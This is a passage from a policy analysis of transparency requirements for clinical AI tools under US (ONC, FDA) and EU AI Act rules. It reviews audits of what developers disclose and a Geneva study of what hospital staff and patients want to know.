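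As of early December 2026, the 31 attributes are still legally required, and a hospital would be sensible to save a copy of them for every tool it uses. HTI-5 does not forbid companies to keep supplying them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone who knows what to ask for.

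The nondiscrimination rule that ONC mentions is a poor substitute because it puts the duty on hospitals. It requires health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. One of the source attributes gave hospitals much of that information, but they will no longer have a right to receive it.

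### Which tools the FDA reviews

ONC's other answer, the FDA, has authority only over software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision software from that category. To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
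- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition makes transparency a way to avoid regulation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA explained what a professional would need for an independent review. The software or its labeling should describe the intended use, the users and the patients, identify the inputs, and summarize in plain language how the algorithm works. It should also describe the data behind the algorithm well enough to judge whether the data represent the patient, and report the results of clinical studies. For each patient, it should flag relevant facts such as missing or unexpected values.

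This is the broadest of the American lists, covering data, the algorithm, performance and, to some extent, the individual output. The invented sepsis formula treats an unmeasured lactate as normal, and this list would address that fault directly by requiring the display to show the nurse that nobody had measured it.

The test's weakness is that the company applies it itself. A developer that believes its software meets all four conditions does not need the FDA's permission to sell it, so the claim that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation may go unchecked. A plain-language summary of a large neural network's method may satisfy a reader without enabling a clinician to review the basis of any single recommendation.

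The 2022 guidance treated software that warns of sepsis as a device, on the grounds that a professional who has to act quickly lacks time for an independent review. It also denied the exemption to software that gives a single recommendation. Since January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The condition about independent review remains because it is in the statute, which the FDA cannot change through guidance.

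Many decision tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out. For those tools, HTI-1 was the only federal rule that required developers to describe their data or report their tests to hospitals.

### What the FDA sees and what it publishes

When a tool is a medical device, the company usually has to send the FDA evidence before selling it. Two documents describe the information the agency would like. One is a set of guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning, which the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. It defines transparency as how well a company communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it, including the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic.

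The words "when available" apply only to the logic. The regulators expect a company to know what its device is for and how well it performs, but they accept that it may be unable to explain how the device reaches its outputs. The principles, which are not binding, also cover who should receive information and when. For example, a company might warn the user on screen at the moment a limitation matters, rather than in a manual.

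The second document, a draft guidance from January 2025, describes what a company should include in its application for an AI-enabled device. For the sepsis alert, the application would cover where the records came from, whom they describe, how the company established who had sepsis, how it built and tuned the model, how the model performed overall and in subgroups, and how the company would monitor it after launch. The company can add a change control plan for future versions. The draft also recommends giving users clear information about the device and includes an example of a model card. Guidance describes what the FDA considers appropriate, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

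The application gives FDA reviewers detailed information about data, process and performance, and a reasonable amount about the algorithm. It includes the company's definition of the condition, which the source attributes did not expressly require. The law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information in the file, so after authorization the public can usually read only a summary of the device, its intended use and the evidence for it. A hospital gets that summary and the device's labeling.

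Filing information with a regulator discloses it but does not verify it. An FDA reviewer can question the company and ask for more data, but normally works from test results the company supplied. The agency can inspect the company's premises and records, and could then check the claim about 12 hospitals against the underlying files, but a favorable decision does not mean that anyone did so.

### Generative AI devices

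The application described above suits a model that a company trained itself on records it can describe. It is harder to complete for a device built on another company's language model, since the device maker may not know what text the model learned from. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The agency asked for views on how to assess the risks of these devices, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterward. It acknowledged that they may carry risks that other AI devices do not.

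A discussion paper imposes no duties. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, and that the agency plans to develop a policy.

The hardest transparency question is what the FDA should accept when data transparency is impossible. It could require device makers to get a description of the training data from their suppliers, but that would keep many language models out of medicine. Accepting more testing instead, repeated for each new version of the model, seems more practical.

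### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require assessment by a notified body, an outside organization that a national government has designated to check products before sale. Those rules require this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis alert would almost certainly be high-risk.

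Six parts of the Act bear on transparency.

| Part of the Act | What it requires for a high-risk system | Kind of transparency | Who benefits or receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Good management of training, validation and test data, which must be relevant and sufficiently representative | Data and process | Nobody directly; the developer has to document its compliance |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file on the system, its development, its data and its tests | Data, algorithmic and process, with performance results | Authorities and notified bodies |
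| Article 12 | Automatic logs of events while the system runs | A record for checking outputs and performance | The developer and the hospital, depending on who controls the logs |
| Article 13 | Instructions that let the user interpret the output and use it properly | Mainly performance results and intended use | The hospital |
| Article 74 | Access to the file, the datasets and, under conditions, the source code | Data, algorithmic and process | Market surveillance authorities |
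| Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Outcome | The person affected, for some systems only |

Article 10 requires more than disclosure. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The developer must also take account of the geographical and functional setting. Alderman and colleagues apply the same test, which is harder to meet than whether a sample matches the hospitals it came from. The Act sets no minimum number of patients from a small group, so a company with 20 cases of sepsis in such a group would still have to judge whether that was enough.

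Developers must also examine their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. This duty would have required the manufacturer of the American program that predicted cost to consider whether spending was a fair measure of need, though the manufacturer might still have reached the wrong answer.

The technical file in Annex IV is the most demanding process record in any of these rules. The developer must describe its main design choices and its reasons, what the system is meant to optimize, the trade-offs it made, and any systems from other companies that it built on. It must also explain where the training data came from and how it selected, labeled and cleaned them. The file must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and a description of changes over the system's life. A notified body could compare the test dates with the date the developer settled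 on its threshold.

Hospitals receive much less information than the technical file contains. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, and the known circumstances in which the system may cause harm. The developer must describe performance for particular groups and give relevant information about the training data only "when appropriate", and must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". The sepsis company might decide that the breakdown of its 12 hospitals in the technical file was not appropriate for the instructions.

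The logs under Article 12 can help investigators reconstruct what happened when a patient deteriorated, including which version of the alert was running. They do not show why the model gave a particular score unless the developer also records the inputs. The hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short for a patient who discovers the harm a year later.

Article 74 allows authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, by remote connection if necessary. An official could use that access to count the hospitals in the sepsis company's files. To see source code, an authority must give reasons for its request, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and first exhaust the checks possible with the data and documents, or find them insufficient. A notified body can examine the trained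 model and its parameters after trying other reasonable ways to verify compliance. Authorities and notified bodies must keep what they learn confidential.

These conditions protect trade secrets but reduce safety somewhat. If a rare fault does not show up in the documents or tests, an authority may have no grounds to request the code that contains it.

### Whether patients can demand an explanation

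Article 86 looks like the right to outcome transparency that many writers want. It applies when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. AI that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device is not on that list. If a sepsis alert of this kind missed a patient's sepsis, the patient could not use Article 86 to ask why, however serious the result.

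Annex III covers some health uses, including systems that sort patients in emergency care, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, and systems that assess risk and set prices for health insurance. It would probably cover a European counterpart of WISeR, the American pilot that helps decide which treatments Medicare will pay for. Some tools, such as a device that ranks patients in an emergency department, could fall into both groups.

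Where the right applies, the organization has to explain only the part the system played in its procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could say that the software ranked the patient as less urgent, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and that the patient's normal blood pressure was the main reason. It would not have to explain the network's internal calculations, which may be impossible to explain accurately.

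The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so patients on a ward with a sepsis alert have no right under that provision to be told about it. EU data protection law gives people access to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions, but that right does not usually cover an alert that only sends a nurse to the bedside.

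### Dates and the medical device revision

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties would apply from August 2, 2026, to systems in Annex III and from August 2, 2027, to devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Under the proposal, the duties would start once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for devices.

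Those dates come from the Commission's proposal, which lawmakers can change before adopting it. Anyone planning around them should check the amended Act, especially for Annex III systems, whose original starting date has passed.

A second proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025, could matter more than the delay. It would revise the EU's medical device rules and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, the list of product laws that determines how the Act applies to regulated products. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but most of them do not apply directly to products in Section B. The Commission can instead write similar requirements into the laws for those products.

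If devices moved to Section B on those terms, Articles 10 to 13 and Article 74 would no longer apply directly to the sepsis alert. Its transparency duties would depend on what the Commission later added to the device rules. Supporters can reasonably argue that device makers already have a notified body, a technical file and a system for reporting incidents, and that two overlapping sets of rules add cost without making patients safer. The argument is weaker for data, because the device rules contain nothing as specific as Article 10 on whom the training data represent. They require evidence of safety and performance, and instructions that cover the intended purpose, patients and risks.

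Until the new duties start, those device rules are the main European source of information about clinical AI, but they keep most of it from the public. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out much diagnostic software.

### Who ends up with the information

Legislators and agencies have most consistently asked for a tool's intended use and performance results. Neither fits clearly into the four categories of transparency, but both appear in the source attributes, in the FDA's documents and in the instructions that European hospitals will receive. This priority is sensible because a hospital that knows whom a tool is for and how it performed elsewhere can plan its own test, even if it knows little about how the tool works.

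American and European rules require less outcome transparency than any other kind. HTI-1 had no item for it, the FDA's principles include a device's logic only when available, and Article 86 excludes most medical devices. This is also defensible, given the weak evidence for explanations of single outputs. The exception is information that a clinician can check immediately, such as which values the software used and which were missing. The FDA's guidance on independent review recommends providing this information, but mainly for software that the agency will never examine.

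Of the four kinds of transparency, process transparency varies most by audience. For a sepsis alert, an FDA reviewer or a notified body can learn how the company defined sepsis, which data it discarded, and when it ran each test. A hospital may learn only that the alert is accurate, and a nurse sees only the alert itself. The most damaging kinds of fault in earlier cases, such as a badly chosen label, would be easiest to recognize in the part of the file that clinicians do not receive.

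There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because regulators have the staff to read a long technical file and companies will be more candid in a file that competitors cannot see. But a regulator usually examines a tool before it reaches most patients, and may miss what is obvious to someone who knows the ward. A nurse might know, for example, that colleagues measure lactate only when they are worried about a patient.

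Confidential filing at least lets someone other than the developer see the information. From December 28, that will not be true of American predictive tools that the FDA does not regulate. If a developer says such a tool was trained on data from 12 hospitals, no federal agency will routinely ask for the files, and a hospital will be entitled to a description of the data only if its contract with the developer says so.

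## How much developers disclose and who reads it

A hospital whose contract has no such clause can read only what companies and regulators choose to publish. For FDA-authorized AI devices, this usually includes a public summary of the device and the evidence for it. Several research teams have audited these summaries, but their audits don't measure how much companies disclose about predictive tools outside the FDA's authority.

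### What the FDA's public summaries contain

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) collected 1,105 summaries published between 2021 and 2025 for *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*. A program searched them for words such as "bias", "interpretability" and "traceability". Seven researchers then judged whether each passage gave real evidence for one of six principles or only mentioned it. The team dropped 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and calculated percentages from the other 519, which makes disclosure look more common than it was. The last column of this table uses all 1,105 instead.

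| Principle | What counted as evidence | Closest kind of transparency | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, estimates of uncertainty, or tests on varied images | Performance results | 57.6% | 27% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on outside data | Performance results | 33.5% | 16% |
| Usability | Tests with users, or attention to clinical workflow | None of the four | 26.2% | 12% |
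| Fairness | Results by patient group, or steps to reduce bias | Mainly performance results | 25.0% | 12% |
| Traceability | Origins of the data and model, logs, or continuing quality checks | Process and data transparency | 8.3% | 4% |
| Explainability | Heat maps or other insight into individual outputs | Outcome transparency | 3.5% | 2% |

Of the 519 summaries, 128 gave no evidence for any principle, which brings the total without evidence to 714, or 65 percent of the original collection. No summary covered all six principles. The scoring was generous in that a single sentence about bias counted as much as a full breakdown by age and race.

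An earlier audit, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), examined the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. The summaries omitted the number of patients or cases in the study for 53.3 percent of devices, the number of sites for 81.6 percent, and the patients' demographic characteristics for 95.5 percent. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only 24 percent reported sensitivity, but this overstates the gap because some of the devices sharpen images or measure organs, and sensitivity is not a natural measure for them.

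A 2024 review of 692 devices, which Salih and colleagues cite, also found that only 3.6 percent of the summaries reported race or ethnicity. Age was missing from 81.6 percent and socioeconomic information from 99.1 percent.

Journal articles fill part of the gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of the studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also reported the product's performance in those groups. Eight studies reported both for race or ethnicity.

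An overall figure can hide a very poor result in one group. Walston and colleagues show how poor with a chest X-ray product whose sensitivity averaged 84 percent across 27 studies. Out of 100 patients with disease, the product misses 16. If 47 of the 100 are women, and all 16 of the missed patients are women, sensitivity among women is 31 ÷ 47, or 66 percent. In general:

lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of the cases

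If a group supplies only 14 of 100 cases, the product could, in the worst case, miss all 14 and still have an overall sensitivity of 84 percent. Walston and colleagues also use the group's share of all patients in place of its share of cases, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group. But a hospital that has only the overall figure cannot rule out the worst case.

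Evidence about effects on patients is scarcer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main measure that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The researchers found trials by following links from the FDA's pages, so they would have missed any that weren't linked there. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 39.4 percent of devices. The newer audit, which counted only publications from registered trials, found them for 0.9 percent.

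### European products

Europe has no equivalent of the FDA's collection of summaries. For *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues gathered the information publicly available in January 2023 about 14 radiology products in a medium-to-high risk class. They used company websites, the European device database and open-access papers with at least one author from the company. One researcher answered 55 questions about each product, giving one point for full information, half a point for partial information and none if the information was missing.

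Scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 percent, with a median of 29.1. Many of the answers can be sorted by type because the questions were specific.

| Kind | Products, out of 14, with at least partial information |
|---|---|
| Data transparency | Where the training data came from: 5. When the company collected them: 3. Patients' characteristics: 3 |
| Algorithmic transparency | The type of input and output: 14. A summary of the method: 7 |
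| Process transparency | Clinicians' part in development: 10. Handling of missing data: 2. Monitoring for bias: 0 |
| Outcome transparency | Some explanation of outputs for the user: 6. A check that explanations marked the right place: 1 |
| Performance results | Any results from validation: 10. Results by demographic group: 5. Results by site: 4 |

Eleven of the 14 products had a complete description of their intended use. The four products without scientific papers scored no higher than 11.8 percent, while the other ten scored at least 22.7 percent, so most of what the public could learn came from journals rather than from the companies' own pages. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites an older count in which only 36 of 100 European products had peer-reviewed performance information.

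The survey was small, and the researcher spent at most ten minutes on each company's website. The products may have changed since, but the European database has been slow to improve. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, from May 2026, describes the database as not yet filled and short of detail on what products do and how companies validated them.

Outcome transparency ranks last in the FDA summaries, but six of the 14 European products offered users some explanation. The type of document may account for the difference, since a company is more likely to show a heat map on its website than in a regulatory summary. Facts about training data and monitoring are scarce in both sources. Intended use and overall performance are the easiest to find, but four of the European products had no validation results.

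### When a summary leaves something out

The regulator may have information that the public cannot see. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 AI devices to its public list in July 2025, it left out most of what the companies had submitted.

In Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute argue that critics often confuse how well a company tested a device with how much of the testing the public can see. In their experience, the FDA expects tests on data from several hospitals that had no part in training, with patients who resemble the intended population. They suspect that companies tested nearly all AI devices that take measurements from scans on real clinical data, even where the public summary mentions none. Lotter adds that summaries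 tend to become less informative when a company modifies a device and applies again.

Diab and Lotter have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, so they know things that outside auditors don't, but they may also view the process more favorably. Their suspicion is hard to check for the same reason that the audits are hard to interpret. In some cases, there is no study to disclose. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices, which found that 24 percent had not gone through a clinical performance study.

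Fehr and colleagues similarly acknowledge that companies in Europe may give authorities and paying customers information that they do not publish. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no breakdown by demographic group in the package inserts of products approved in Japan, but noted that the regulator's review reports may contain more.

An unpublished test is not much more useful than no test to a hospital choosing between two tools. If a company's summary of its study doesn't mention patients over 80, the hospital's committee cannot tell whether the study excluded them or the summary just didn't report them. The committee can ask the company, and the answer may be reassuring, but someone has to notice the omission first.

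Diab and Lotter propose a mandatory checklist for the summaries and a third-party database of performance results. A checklist would at least let readers tell whether a developer skipped a test or just left it out of the summary.

### Who opens a model card

ONC stated that clinicians rarely opened model cards during care but did not publish a count to support this. The European interview study *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* also describes model cards as increasingly important but not yet widely used. It argues that clinicians need to check AI tools themselves but lack the training, time and information from manufacturers to do so, and proposes mandatory, standardized documentation.

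Some who commented on ONC's rule replied that the main readers are hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. If they are right, a document can be useful even when few clinicians view it at the bedside, and a count would need to measure more than those views. Suppose a committee of eight reads the card for the sepsis alert once and decides not to switch the alert on for children. The software would record eight views in a year, none of them from the thousands of nurses, but the card would have affected every child on the wards.

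Nonalgorithmic describes a second use for the card, as a record of what the vendor promised, which the hospital can later compare with the tool's performance. Someone has to keep the card for this purpose, though again nobody needs to open it often.

It is less certain that committees do this work. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* collects figures from several surveys of hospitals. In one, 47.4 percent had not assessed their tools' accuracy and 51.4 percent had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, of hospitals that had adopted AI, 70.7 percent had assessed accuracy and 56.9 percent had assessed bias. The figures differ, but in both surveys at least a large minority of hospitals were not making these checks. A hospital that does not check accuracy is unlikely to read a model card closely, though it might be relying on the card instead of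 testing the tool.

Part of the problem may be how regulators and companies write these documents. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, written at the FDA, acknowledges that much of the device information on the agency's website is written by or for manufacturers. It suggests adding graphics and plain-language summaries for other readers.

### What hospital staff and patients asked for in Geneva

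If few people read what developers supply, that may be because the information doesn't address their questions. Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked people at Geneva University Hospitals what they wanted to know before showing them any list. The panel began with 31 volunteers, including 11 health professionals, four patient representatives, three medical students and several software developers and administrators. They met for six workshops of about an hour each.

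At the start of a series of six workshops on AI, 29 participants answered a questionnaire. All had used AI privately and 24 had used it at work, but 13 had never heard of AI transparency. Even so, 25 rated it important or very important. Not all the participants were clinicians, and people who volunteer for six workshops on AI probably care more about transparency than their colleagues do.

Without prompting, participants most often asked where the tool's information came from, whether AI was in use, what sort of data it used, and whether a person reviewed its output. Stein and colleagues interviewed American patient advisers, who had similar priorities.

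In the second workshop, participants sorted 26 possible indicators into essential, useful and accessory.

| Indicator | Share who called it essential |
|---|---|
| The ability to request human review of an automated decision | 84% |
| The factors that determined the output | 68% |
| Documentation of the training data | 68% |
| The model's confidence in its output | 68% |
| Environmental impact | 4% |

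The most popular item is human review, which gives patients a way to do something about a decision rather than information about the tool. A hospital could offer it even if the tool's developer had published nothing. The next two are outcome transparency and data transparency, and the public documents that the auditors read contain little of either.

Participants sorted the cards under the rule that "the impossible does not exist", so they could call something essential without considering whether it was feasible. Later workshops asked about practical measures, and the answers became more specific. The panel accepted 79 of 151 proposals unchanged and rejected only two. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, even though disclosure of AI use had been among the most common requests at the start.

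Participants also wanted more transparency as AI came closer to treatment. On a ten-point scale, the minimum they would accept rose from about 6.5 for a public information chatbot to more than 7.7 for a tool that recommends treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do did not persuade people that they needed less information. It changed these scores by 0.25 points at most, but individual answers varied far more than that, so the briefing may have had a small effect that the study could not detect.

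The information people request in a workshop may differ from what they read on a night shift. Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to measure how staff use the tools once the hospital has added the accepted features.

### Weak incentives or low demand

Developers may disclose little because they gain nothing from it. Abulibdeh and colleagues make this argument about clinical trials, which cost money, take time and might produce a bad result. Start-ups depend on short funding cycles, and investors reward FDA clearance more than proof that patients benefit. Insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not such proof exists. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That older product may never have had a trial either.

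This explanation is convincing for trials, which a company has to pay for, but less so for facts the company already has, such as the names of 12 hospitals, which cost almost nothing to publish. Fehr and colleagues suggest other reasons for such gaps, including vague definitions of transparency and fear of giving away trade secrets, but they think the main one is that disclosure was voluntary.

The other explanation is that buyers do not ask for disclosure. The hospital surveys give this some support, as does a recent dispute over responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers who take that view may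 want a guarantee from the developer more than a model card.

Weak incentives to disclose and low demand for disclosure overlap, because demand from buyers is an incentive. If every large hospital refused to buy a sepsis alert without results by ethnic group, the developer would have a strong reason to publish them. Poor disclosure can also reduce demand, since a committee that has found nothing useful in ten model cards may not read another. Knowing which problem comes first would still help in choosing a remedy. A rule that forces disclosure would fix weak incentives, but if nobody reads what developers disclose, the money spent on the rule might do more good paying for staff who can.

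In 2021, the FDA called for more attention to transparency, safety and bias in AI devices. Lin and colleagues found that 2.5 percent of devices cleared before 2021 had a public assessment of bias, compared with 19.3 percent of those cleared from 2021 onward. In Salih and colleagues' final sample, the share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 percent in 2021 to 33.5 percent in 2025. These increases fit the idea that developers respond to a regulator's requests, even without a firm rule. But the FDA had also called for more attention to safety, and the share of devices with reported safety assessments fell from 36.8 to 13.4 percent. Salih and colleagues found no overall improvement by year.

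Walston and colleagues detected no difference between company-sponsored and independent studies in how often they reported subgroup performance. The odds ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no difference, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.49 to 1.92, so the odds for sponsored studies could be half as high or nearly twice as high. If companies were suppressing awkward results, the studies they paid for should report subgroup performance less often. The result therefore tentatively suggests that leaving out subgroups is a habit of researchers and journals generally, and not mainly a tactic of vendors.

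Weak incentives seem to better explain missing trials. It is unclear which of the two explanations better fits missing facts about data and development that would be easy to report, because none of these audits compares the same companies with and without a duty to disclose, or records what buyers asked for.

The end of the American requirement on December 28 will allow such a comparison. Researchers could save the 31 source attributes for a sample of tools now and check again in a year. If developers keep supplying them only to hospitals whose contracts require them, demand can partly replace a rule. The incentives are too weak without a rule if developers stop supplying them even to large customers who ask. Logs showing who opened the attributes, and whether they did so before a purchase or during care, would show how much demand there was before the requirement ended.

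An experiment could test more directly whether disclosure changes readers' decisions. Hospital committees would evaluate the same invented alert, and a randomly chosen half would also receive a label stating that nobody had tested the alert outside the 12 hospitals where it was trained. If both groups approved the alert equally often, that would suggest that better labels alone would not protect patients.
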